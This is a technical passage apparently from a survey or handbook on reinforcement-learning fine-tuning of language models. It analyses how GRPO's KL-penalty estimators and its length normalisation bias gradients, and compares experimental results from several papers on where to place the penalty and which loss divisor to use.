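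Most of this gap comes from the missing weight. The old policy produced this token in 10% of samples, so GRPO's average push is $0.1\times(-99)=-9.9$. A true forward-KL penalty would give a push equal to the current probability minus the reference probability, or −0.099. GRPO's penalty on old samples can therefore be a hundred times too strong, even when judged as a forward-KL penalty.

When correcting $k_2$, the program must hold $\rho$ constant. The derivative of $k_2$ is already the complete gradient, so differentiating $\rho$ as well adds an unwanted sampling part. In the two-answer example, this lowers the gradient from 0.222 to 0.172. With $k_3$, the program must differentiate $\rho$, because holding it constant would bring back the gradient of forward KL.

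Liu and colleagues note that with $k_1$ in the reward, the importance ratio already multiplies the whole advantage, including the penalty. A small error remains if the program calculates the log-ratio only once, when it samples the response, because the penalty then measures how far the old policy had drifted rather than how far the current policy has.

The DeepSeek report calls its corrected gradient unbiased, but this is true only of each token given the text before it. The ratio $\rho$ doesn't correct for how likely the current policy would be to write that earlier text, and the loss still leaves out a token's effect on later divergence. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response. Shah and colleagues warn that this product varies enormously for long responses, which is why practical methods use token-level ratios.

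*DeepSeek-V3.2* also departs from the original GRPO in its formula for the advantage, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The paper also reports that the best strength for the penalty depends on the subject, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

### A bug or a different penalty by design

Tang and Munos call the use of $k_3$ in the loss a bug. Their best argument generalises the estimate to

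$$k_1+\lambda\,(w-1)$$

where $\lambda$ is now any constant. The added term averages to zero, so this is an unbiased estimate of the KL for every $\lambda$, and $k_3$ is the case $\lambda=1$. When a program differentiates it, the average result is $\lambda$ times the gradient of forward KL. With $\lambda=0$ there is no penalty, with $\lambda=2$ the penalty doubles, and with a negative $\lambda$ training pushes the policy away from the reference. Schulman added the term only to reduce noise in a measurement. In GRPO the whole regularising effect comes from it, and the strength of the penalty depends on a constant that has no effect on the quantity it is supposed to measure.

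Zhang and colleagues see $k_3$ as a legitimate penalty in its own right. They relate it to the unnormalised KL, a version of the divergence for distributions whose probabilities need not add up to one:

$$\mathrm{UKL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\sum_y\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\pi_\theta(y)\big)$$

The second sum corrects for any difference in total probability. Dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y)$ gives $k_3$, so $k_3$ is the natural sample estimate of this divergence, and its extra term makes this correction as well as reducing noise.

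This gives a good reason for the form of $k_3$, but it doesn't justify GRPO's gradient. A language model's probabilities always add up to one, so the second sum is zero, and the unnormalised KL has the same value and gradient as the ordinary one. A program that differentiates $k_3$ without $\rho$ still leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from sampling. Zhang and colleagues say that GRPO's update doesn't in general follow its apparent objective, and they add the missing weight. The two papers disagree about whether $k_3$ belongs in a loss. Both find GRPO's original use of it wrong, at least on old samples, and DeepSeek's later change is consistent with that.

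A trainer might still prefer forward KL, because it stops the policy from abandoning any answer that the reference gives with reasonable probability. In that case the written objective should contain forward KL, and the trainer should choose $\beta$ with its optimum in mind. In the two-answer example at $\beta=0.1$, that optimum leaves the bad answer with a probability of 4.8%, which a trainer who had written reverse KL would not expect.

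## What the choice of KL gradient does to trained models

Putting $k_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, pulls the policy towards the forward-KL optimum instead of the optimum of the written objective. A run of a few hundred steps may be too short for the difference to be noticeable. Training experiments suggest that whether it is noticeable depends mainly on how far the policy drifts from the reference.

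### Small and large drift

Close to the reference policy, the correct KL gradient and the gradient from putting $k_3$ in the loss are nearly the same, so the two penalties should give similar results in a run with little drift. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with a reward for matching the reference answer, and plotted the training reward against the policy's accumulated reverse KL. At $\beta=0.001$, the model reached about the same reward for a given amount of drift with either penalty. With $k_1$ in the loss, which has no regularising effect, the model drifted furthest for the same reward. Tang and Munos suspect that the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss would give different results in longer runs, where the policy moves further, but they did not test this.

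They studied large drift using on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes responses and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of a larger one. The student was an 8B model, and a 70B model replaced the reference policy. There was no reward, so the KL was the only objective. Among the token-level losses, the one with the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while $k_3$ reduced it only slightly. Adding each token's effect on later tokens to the gradient reduced the KL faster still, especially with less noisy versions of that gradient.

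Reverse KL is a slightly unfair measure of a method that minimises forward KL, but pulling the student towards the teacher should reduce both. In Tang and Munos's simulated problem with 100 possible answers, $k_3$ did reduce reverse KL, only more slowly. Noise probably explains much of the poor result in distillation. When the student samples tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, $k_3$ gives them all a multiplier close to 1, however unlikely they are. Updates with nearly the same multiplier on every token average out to almost nothing, so the signal has to come from tokens that are likely under the teacher but that the student seldom samples. With four samples per gradient estimate, most batches will miss those tokens.

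### Four placements on mathematics problems

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss, at $\beta$ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every run used fresh samples, five responses per prompt and leave-one-out advantages, so neither clipping nor division by the group's spread could affect the results.

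| Placement | Expected gradient of the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | reverse KL | stable, highest accuracy |
| $k_3$ in the loss | forward KL, token by token | stable, lower accuracy |
| $k_1$ in the loss | zero | unstable at some values of $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the stable Qwen runs performed about as well as a run with no penalty, as the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise from $k_1$ made the other runs unstable. This noise grows with $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, the term is equivalent to subtracting 1 from every advantage, which is as large as the full reward for a right answer. But Llama trained stably at $\beta=0.1$ and not at $\beta=0.05$, so some of these outcomes were probably due to chance.

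The most important comparison in practice is between the two stable placements. Shah and colleagues tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows the average relative improvement from using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss, at $\beta=0.05$.

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
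|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative figures, so a 19% gain would take a score of 40% to about 48%. The correct gradient did better on every task, but the gain was larger outside mathematics for Qwen and in mathematics for Llama. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook for people who run RL training, recommends putting the KL in the reward and cites a large advantage on out-of-domain tests. Only the Qwen result fits that description.

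Shah and colleagues also tested the prediction that adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient. They trained Qwen for 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$ with $k_1$ in both places, $k_3$ in both places, $k_1$ in the reward alone and $k_3$ in the loss alone. The first three have the correct expected gradient, and all three beat $k_3$ in the loss alone. Using $k_1$ in the reward alone was best on mathematics, and $k_3$ in both places was best on the other subjects. The success of $k_3$ in both places is the paper's strongest evidence for the theory, because $k_3$ in the reward alone had made training collapse. The run with $k_1$ in both places also did well, despite including the noisy term blamed for the earlier instability. Perhaps a working penalty limits the effects of that noise.

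### Why the correct gradient came out ahead

Tang and Munos found almost no difference between the two penalties on MATH, while Shah and colleagues found a consistent difference. Both results can be right, because Tang and Munos compared runs at equal drift and Shah and colleagues compared them at equal $\beta$, which doesn't give the two penalties the same strength. Forward KL was the stronger penalty in the previous section's examples. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different penalties could therefore lie at different points on the same curve of reward against drift.

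This matters because in Shah and colleagues' main experiments a weaker penalty gave better results with both placements. The best value of $\beta$ was the smallest they tried, 0.05, so $k_3$ in the loss might do as well as the other method with a smaller $\beta$. Comparing the methods at equal drift, or tuning $\beta$ separately for each, would show whether it does.

Only $k_1$ in the reward accounts for a token's effect on later drift, and this difference between the placements remains when the policy stays near the reference. A third run with the correct reverse-KL gradient for each token alone, such as $k_2$ in the loss, would show how much of the gain comes from the direction of the KL and how much from accounting for later tokens. Shah and colleagues left $k_2$ out of their study.

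They looked for an explanation of the accuracy gap in the trained policies. Forward KL from the reference stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss, as expected if training penalises forward KL, and entropy (how varied the policy's token choices are) stayed lower with $k_1$ in the reward. They concluded that neither observation directly explains the gap.

Putting $k_1$ in the reward is still a sensible default when the samples are fresh, because it follows the written objective and did best in the most controlled comparison available. *What Broke & Why* recommends it until training libraries adopt $k_3$ weighted by the importance ratio, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Switching to the weighted $k_3$ would change the penalty, though, because it works token by token.

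### Training on older samples

Large runs often generate responses and train at the same time, so the responses come from a policy several updates old. None of the four placements has the right expected gradient in this setting. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct asynchronously on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and $\beta=0.005$. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10.

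Even so, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss both kept training stable in cases where it became unstable without a penalty. A biased pull towards the reference was therefore much more useful than none. $k_1$ in the reward again did better than $k_3$ in the loss in the tests after the MATH run.

Runs with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward were unstable again. With fresh samples, $k_1$ in the loss adds only noise, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that its gradient is biased on old ones. A short calculation shows which way the bias points. If the samples come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the program leaves out the importance ratio,

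$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\nabla_\theta k_1\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Minimising $k_1$ therefore *increases* the divergence from the policy that generated the samples. If the old policy gave an answer a probability of 0.8, the term pushes the probability further down when the current policy gives it 0.7, and further up when the current policy gives it 0.9. The term amplifies whatever change the first steps make, which may be why Shah and colleagues saw worse instability when they took several updates per batch.

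A similar failure appears in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, treat the whole response as one action and replace its log-probability with a lower bound they can estimate. They compared training on Sudoku puzzles with each of the three KL estimates in the loss. With $k_1$, the reward rose, then fell to zero, while the KL estimate dropped sharply below zero. We would expect this from a term that lowers the probability of the sampled responses. With $k_2$, training was stable and reached the highest reward.

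The reward stayed low with $k_3$, but this is weak evidence against forward KL as a penalty, because $k_3$ can produce extreme gradients when it is computed over a whole response. It then contains the exponential of the summed log-ratio. If the reference gives a 256-token response a log-probability higher by only 0.05 per token, the sum is 12.8. The gradient of the response's log-probability is then multiplied by −12.8 under $k_2$ and by about −360,000 under $k_3$. Ou and colleagues recorded rare, extreme spikes in the gradient with $k_3$. GRPO computes $k_3$ separately for each token, so its exponentials are usually much smaller.

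### Evidence for the token-level penalty

Zhang and Ba reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Shah and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and measured its average accuracy over seven question sets. In most runs, they also replaced the fixed reference policy with a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

| Run | KL penalty | Reference | Accuracy |
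|---|---|---|---|
| WARP, an earlier method | reverse, whole response | moving | 10.6% |
| GRPO | $k_3$ in the loss | fixed | 31.2% |
| GRPO | $k_3$ in the loss | moving | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | reverse, per token | moving | 36.4% |
| Top-k forward KL | forward, per token | moving | 42.3% |
| Top-k reverse KL with an entropy term | reverse, per token | moving | 42.5% |

The top-k runs sum the KL exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and sample one of the rest. Zhang and Ba cite WARP's low score in support of their token-level penalty, but WARP is a separate method and may differ from GRPO in more than its KL.

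In the other rows, top-k forward KL scored 7.5 points higher than $k_3$ in the loss, although the two have the same expected gradient apart from the correction for old samples. Switching to the correct token-level direction gained only 1.6 points over $k_3$, so a less noisy estimate of the "wrong" penalty helped far more here.

Forward KL also beat reverse KL by 5.9 points when both used the top-k estimate. The policy kept higher entropy under forward KL for most of training. When Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the rest, reverse KL caught up, but the term made little difference to forward KL. So the benefit of forward KL in this experiment seems to have come from keeping the policy's entropy higher, which a trainer can also do with an explicit entropy term.

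A moving reference also changes the written objective. The penalty limits how far the policy can move in total when the reference is fixed, but mostly limits how fast the policy moves when the reference follows it. In the second case, $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{R/\beta}/Z$ no longer describes the policy at the end of the run. Zhang and Ba's results are therefore weak evidence about which gradient works best for the fixed-reference objective that Shah and colleagues studied.

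### Leaving the penalty out

If $\beta$ is zero, as in many reasoning runs, the choice of KL gradient has no effect. Some evidence favours leaving the penalty out. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with fresh samples on CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output from its input or the reverse. The run without a penalty did better than every run with $\beta=0.1$.

Other runs needed a KL penalty. Zhang and Ba found that a small positive $\beta$ was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in runs with a single sparse reward at the end, GRPO's error rose during training without the penalty. Those models started from scratch, so the penalty measured drift from the policy that had just generated the samples. It limited how far repeated updates on one batch could move the policy, rather than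 preserving a pretrained model's abilities.

A penalty may also fail to rescue a run that has begun to deteriorate. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training from around the point where over-optimisation appears, using the best policy so far as the reference. The penalties it tested included $k_2$ and $k_3$, and it concluded that KL regularisation was not enough to make training both stable and productive.

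### Collapse under the exact objective

Even a perfect gradient only leads to the policy that the written objective ranks highest, and the trainer may not want that policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the optimum by comparing two answers, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

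Small differences in reward become large differences in probability when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.001$, an answer that scores 0.01 higher than another has its probability relative to that answer multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A reward model's scores are rarely exactly equal, so the optimum can put almost all its probability on one of several good answers.

Answers with equal reward keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference model. If the reference generates one correct solution 100 times less often than another, that solution stays 100 times rarer whatever the value of $\beta$. The same holds for forward KL, so GX-Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that a forward-KL penalty will produce varied answers.

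Their argument explains why RL doesn't create variety, but it doesn't explain every loss of variety seen in practice. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which single-attempt accuracy rises but pass@k falls, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. With 1-or-0 rewards, the exact optimum raises the pass rate $p$ on every prompt that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Since pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises with $p$, the exact optimum can't cause the fall in pass@k.

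*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that fits better. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. The paper attributes mode collapse to the fact that a real model may be unable to represent that distribution. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often under the reference, and training can't get the first above 95% accuracy or the second above 80%. If only the shares of the two methods can still change, the objective is highest when the odds of using the first rather than the second are $e^{0.15/\beta}$ to 1. At $\beta=0.04$, the model uses the first method 98% of the time. A model that could avoid all the errors would keep both methods, in proportion to how often each gave a correct answer under the reference. Since the same parameters serve every prompt, abandoning the second method could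 also lower the pass rate on problems that only it can solve.

(*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* also states that GRPO optimises precisely the KL-controlled objective. Its analysis of that objective doesn't depend on this claim, which is wrong for GRPO as originally written.)

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their method, MARA, picks a good answer $z$ that is likely under the reference, and raises the reward of each other good answer $y$ to

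$$R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At $\beta=0.1$, a correct answer $y$ that is 100 times rarer than $z$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gets a bonus of 0.46, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. Subtracting the usual KL penalty, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, from the reward with this bonus cancels the reference probability of $y$ and leaves a constant minus $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which rewards entropy among good answers.

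GX-Chen and colleagues report that, with either direction of KL, language models and a molecule-design model produced more varied output with no loss of quality. Taken literally, though, the new optimum gives equal probability to every response that counts as good, including strange or garbled ones that the reference model would almost never write. The method is safest when the reward distinguishes these from good answers, which a checker that reads only the final answer cannot do.

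## How length normalisation favours long wrong answers

Setting $\beta$ to zero removes every problem with the KL gradient, but the program still has to combine thousands of token losses into one number. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group. Averaging over tokens divides a response's advantage by its length, so longer wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token.

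### Why the baseline no longer cancels

Leave out clipping, the KL term and the division by the group's spread, which multiplies every answer in a group by the same factor. With a fixed baseline $b$, GRPO's expected update for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y)-b}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(y)}{|y|}\right]-b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right]$$

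A baseline normally drops out of the expected gradient because it multiplies the average score, which is zero. With length normalisation, it multiplies the average of the score divided by the response length, which is the gradient of the average of $1/|y|$. That gradient is not zero, because changing the policy changes the lengths of its responses.

The update is the same as plain REINFORCE with a reward of $(1-b)/|y|$ for a right answer and $-b/|y|$ for a wrong one. Shorter right answers therefore get larger rewards and longer wrong answers get smaller penalties, although the written objective includes neither effect. Prompts that the model never solves contribute nothing to the update, so the push towards long wrong answers comes from prompts that the model solves some of the time.

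These substitute rewards depend on $b$. GRPO sets $b$ to the group's mean reward, which on average equals the pass rate and so changes during training. Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly 25% of the time and could shift towards either of two better kinds of answer: 200-token answers that are right 40% of the time, or 1,000-token answers that are right 80% of the time. The average substitute reward is $0.15/200=0.00075$ for the short answers and $0.55/1000=0.00055$ for the long ones, so the update favours the short answers. Once the pass rate exceeds 30%, it favours the long ones.

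In general, no fixed objective has this update as its gradient. With $b$ equal to the pass rate $p$, the last term becomes $p\,\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$. This is the gradient of some function only if $\nabla_\theta\,p$ and $\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[1/|y|]$ are always parallel, which would mean that no parameter change could affect length without also affecting accuracy. Dividing by the group's spread, unlike dividing by length, gives gradient ascent on a known function, the arcsine.

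### The eight answers, token by token

The table shows the centred advantages from the running example after division by each of three divisors. Each entry is the multiplier on one token's score, in thousandths, leaving out the common factor of one eighth. The eight answers have 4,200 tokens in total, or 525 on average.

| Answers | Own length (GRPO) | All tokens in the group (DAPO) | A constant, here 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) |
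|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | 3.75 | 1.43 | 0.75 |
| Right, 400 tokens | 1.88 | 1.43 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1.25 | −0.48 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.48 | −0.25 |

Under GRPO, each token in a 200-token wrong answer gets five times the penalty of each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer. With the other two divisors, the per-token penalties are equal.

GRPO also averages its KL term over the response's tokens, which weakens the penalty on long responses. The written objective sums the divergence over tokens. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.01, the summed penalty is $2\beta$ for a 200-token response and $10\beta$ for a 1,000-token one, while the averaged penalty is $0.01\beta$ for either. GRPO divides the reward term by the same length, so the balance between reward and penalty on each token stays the same, but each token in a long response does less to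 keep the policy near the reference.

Some methods average only the penalty and leave the reward whole. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), on answering questions in one language from documents in another, argues for this because a summed penalty grows with length and can favour short outputs. Averaging also makes $\beta$ easier to tune across datasets, according to the paper. But it moves the optimum. With the penalty averaged, the best policy is

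$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,(R(y)-\lambda)}{\beta}-1\right)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The effective penalty strength is now $\beta/|y|$. Two right answers no longer keep the relative odds they had under the reference, because the longer one gains more.

### What each divisor leaves behind

The choice of divisor determines what gets equal weight. The table lists the token mean twice because a program can divide by the number of tokens in one group or in the whole batch.

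| Divisor | What counts equally | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Each response's own length | every response | towards short right answers and long wrong ones |
| All tokens in the group | every token in a group | prompts with long answers count for less, plus a weak form of the length bias |
| All tokens in the batch | every token in a batch | a trace of the length bias |
| A constant | every token in the run | none |

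The token mean still has a weak length bias because a response's own tokens count towards the divisor. If one of the 1,000-token wrong answers had stopped at 200 tokens, the group's total would have been 3,400 tokens instead of 4,200. The extra 800 tokens therefore cut that answer's penalty per token by 19%, compared with 80% under GRPO. In a batch of 1,024 answers with the same average length as this group, the same 800 tokens would cut it by about 0.15%.

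The constant divisor gives the right expected update but a noisier one. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and computed each response's gradient. The variance grew roughly in proportion to response length. If that holds generally and the responses are independent, the per-response mean has the least noise relative to the size of its gradient, and the token mean and the constant divisor tie for second. In the running example, their formula gives those two 29% more relative noise than GRPO's per-response mean. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing variance. Lambert notes that practitioners often choose whichever method is most numerically stable or has the least variance in its loss.

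He and colleagues propose a divisor that they call both unbiased and least noisy. Its basic form weights each response by $1/|y|$, then rescales the weights to a fixed total. Within a group, the relative weights are the same as GRPO's, so short wrong answers still get five times the penalty per token that long ones do. The proof of unbiasedness treats lengths as fixed and assumes that responses of every length have the same expected gradient. In the running example, all the 1,000-token answers are wrong, so that assumption fails. The method corrects GRPO's overall step size, which otherwise shrinks as responses get longer, but leaves the length bias in place.

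### Do long wrong answers get too much weight?

If every token counts equally, wrong answers can dominate the update. In the example, the right answers have 600 tokens, each with an advantage of 0.75, for a total of 450. The wrong ones have 3,600 tokens at −0.25, for a total of −900. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this "sign-length coupling" and treat it as a bias of the token mean. *SPO++* (2026), on training agents, quantifies it as the average weight per token, which equals the covariance between length and advantage divided by the mean length, or −0.107 in this example.

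Dividing by a constant produces the same imbalance, yet its expected update is exactly parallel to the gradient of expected reward, so the imbalance is not a bias relative to the written objective. The weights on right and wrong tokens don't have to balance because each token's score averages to zero given the text before it.

The imbalance changes the reported loss, which in the example starts each update at 0.107 instead of zero under the token mean. Huang and colleagues plot a loss that stays far above zero under the token mean, and take this as confirmation of the bias. But the same curve would appear whenever wrong answers are longer than right ones, regardless of how good the gradient is.

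The imbalance still adds noise, which is a reason to remove it. *SPO++* subtracts a mean that weights each response by its token count. If gradient variance is proportional to response length, this mean is close to the constant baseline that minimises the variance. In a large batch, the mean barely depends on any one response, so subtracting it does not change the expected gradient direction.

The remedy from Huang and colleagues averages the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each. For large groups and centred advantages, the expected update works out as

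$$\left(\frac{1-p}{\bar L_+}+\frac{p}{\bar L_-}\right)\nabla_\theta\,p$$

where $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$ are the mean lengths of right and wrong answers. For each prompt this is parallel to the true gradient, so the method only reweights prompts. In small groups the length bias partly returns. A group's only right answer, for instance, has its advantage divided by its own length, exactly as in GRPO.

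### How small batches bring the bias back

A batch of long responses often doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory. The usual solution is gradient accumulation, in which the program splits the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients before updating the model. If the program takes a token mean within each micro-batch, it divides every token's loss by the number of tokens in that micro-batch instead of the number in the whole batch.

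Suppose the program processes the eight answers in pairs. One pair has a right and a wrong answer of 200 tokens each, and another has two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each. The program divides the first pair's summed loss by 400 and the second's by 2,000, so a token in the short wrong answer again gets five times the penalty of a token in the long ones. With one response per micro-batch, the token mean is exactly GRPO's per-response mean. Sorting responses by length, which saves computation, has nearly the same effect because each micro-batch then contains responses of similar length.

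To avoid this, the program can divide every micro-batch's summed loss by a constant, or by the number of tokens in the whole batch, counted before it starts. Processors that share a batch need a common divisor for the same reason.

*Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) measured the effect of such shifting weights in supervised training of speech models. Grouping recordings of similar length during the first pass through the data appeared to lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.175. When a fixed divisor replaced each batch's own token count, perplexity was 0.024 higher with grouping, a difference that was not statistically significant over eight pairs of runs. Changing the divisor made almost no difference with shuffled data, so the changed weights seem to explain the apparent benefit. This experiment can't show whether wrong answers get longer, because supervised training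 has no negative advantages.

### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues identified the length bias in March 2025, when researchers were trying to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by RL without any supervised fine-tuning. Its responses had grown steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argued that GRPO's loss might account for part of the growth.

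When the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model was trained on MATH questions with either GRPO or Dr. GRPO, its responses grew longer while the reward was rising. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept growing only under GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO. Results were similar for Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on mathematical text. Accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO restrained the growth in length.

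Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, but the change in the length of wrong answers probably comes more from removing the division by length, because dividing by the spread scales long and short answers within a group equally. However, dividing by the spread does change how much weight hard prompts get, and hard prompts may lead to longer answers.

Liu and colleagues also examined the PPO code in five open-source projects: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by response length, although the original PPO objective does not. They report that this mismatch predates GRPO and suspect that it came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Two of the projects were reproductions of R1-Zero. Their responses also grew longer, but because their code had this bias,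 that growth was not independent evidence that RL lengthens reasoning without it. The fix is to divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of the response's token count.

### How much of the growth comes from the bias

The bias makes wrong answers longer and right ones shorter, so its effect on average length isn't obvious. A simple model helps. Suppose each update changes the log-probability of every response in proportion to its reward. The average length then changes by the covariance between length and reward, which for the written objective is

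$$p(1-p)\,(\bar L_+-\bar L_-)$$

Responses get longer if right answers are longer than wrong ones. Under GRPO, with the substitute rewards and $b=p$, the change is

$$-\bar L\,p(1-p)\left(\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\,\Big|\,\text{right}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\,\Big|\,\text{wrong}\Big]\right)$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean length of all answers. If right and wrong answers have the same range of lengths, both expressions are zero: the push towards short right answers exactly cancels the push towards long wrong ones. In the running example, where wrong answers are longer, both updates shorten the average answer. GRPO shortens it 31% less than an update that divides by a constant 525 tokens. In this model, then, the bias doesn't start the growth, but it weakens the correction once long answers are mostly wrong.

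This fits the timing in Liu and colleagues' runs. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, which suggests that longer answers were earning more reward. Answer lengths under the two methods diverged only later, when extra length no longer helped much.

In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. They found a much larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. In their setup, clipping removed more wrong answers than right ones, so the remaining updates mainly favoured short right answers. Under otherwise identical settings, responses from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. When they added a set of harder mathematics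 problems to the training data, responses grew longer under GSPO too.

Multiplying each response's loss by its length removes GSPO's division. After this change, average response length on validation questions rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 6,757 to 11,014 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Their accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8% to 14.7% and from 76.7% to 83.6%, respectively. So removing the bias can make responses longer, the opposite of what happened with Dr. GRPO. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes another case where the bias favours short outputs. The model had to find all the objects in crowded images, and short outputs tended to earn positive advantages early in training. Per-response averaging then pushed the model to report fewer objects, so the developers switched to a constant divisor.

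In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried to shorten responses with a published method that samples 16 responses and trains only on the shortest ones, in their case eight. On both models they tried, responses ended up longer than without the filter. They attribute this to the filter discarding long wrong answers that training would otherwise have made less likely. GRPO's division by length has a similar but milder effect, because it reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer without removing it.

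### Whether longer reasoning helps

Liu, Yin and colleagues treat faster growth in length as a sign of greater ability, and their accuracy figures support that for their runs. Nohara and colleagues tested this more directly by training models with length penalties of different strengths. In many settings, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The best penalised run of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalised run scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The unpenalised run used the token mean, so responses can grow past the useful length even without per-response averaging.

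They also sampled many answers per problem and checked the most common one. It kept getting more accurate as responses grew longer, but individual answers differed from it more often. Doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens left the pattern unchanged, so cut-off answers don't explain the decline. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, accuracy was still rising at the longest lengths for two of the three models. The best length therefore depends on the problems, and a trainer can't tell from a rising average length alone whether the model is reasoning better.

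### Which divisor trains better

Experiments that change only the divisor have produced different results about which divisor works best. Huang and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for judging stability, because they report both the best accuracy during 500 training steps and the accuracy at the end, averaged over six mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Model and training set | Per-response mean, best / final | Token mean, best / final | Balanced Aggregation, best / final |
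|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% / 34.5% | 36.0% / 33.6% | 36.3% / 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% / 31.7% | 35.4% / 32.9% | 34.2% / 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% / 44.8% | 48.8% / 43.6% | 49.3% / 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% / 46.1% | 48.4% / 43.5% | 48.8% / 46.4% |

The best scores differ little, but accuracy fell more under the token mean by the end of training in all four settings. Huang and colleagues attribute the results to response length. Lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes per-response averaging distort more. They varied less for Qwen3-1.7B, but its wrong answers were longer than its right ones by a wider margin, which gives wrong answers more weight under the token mean.

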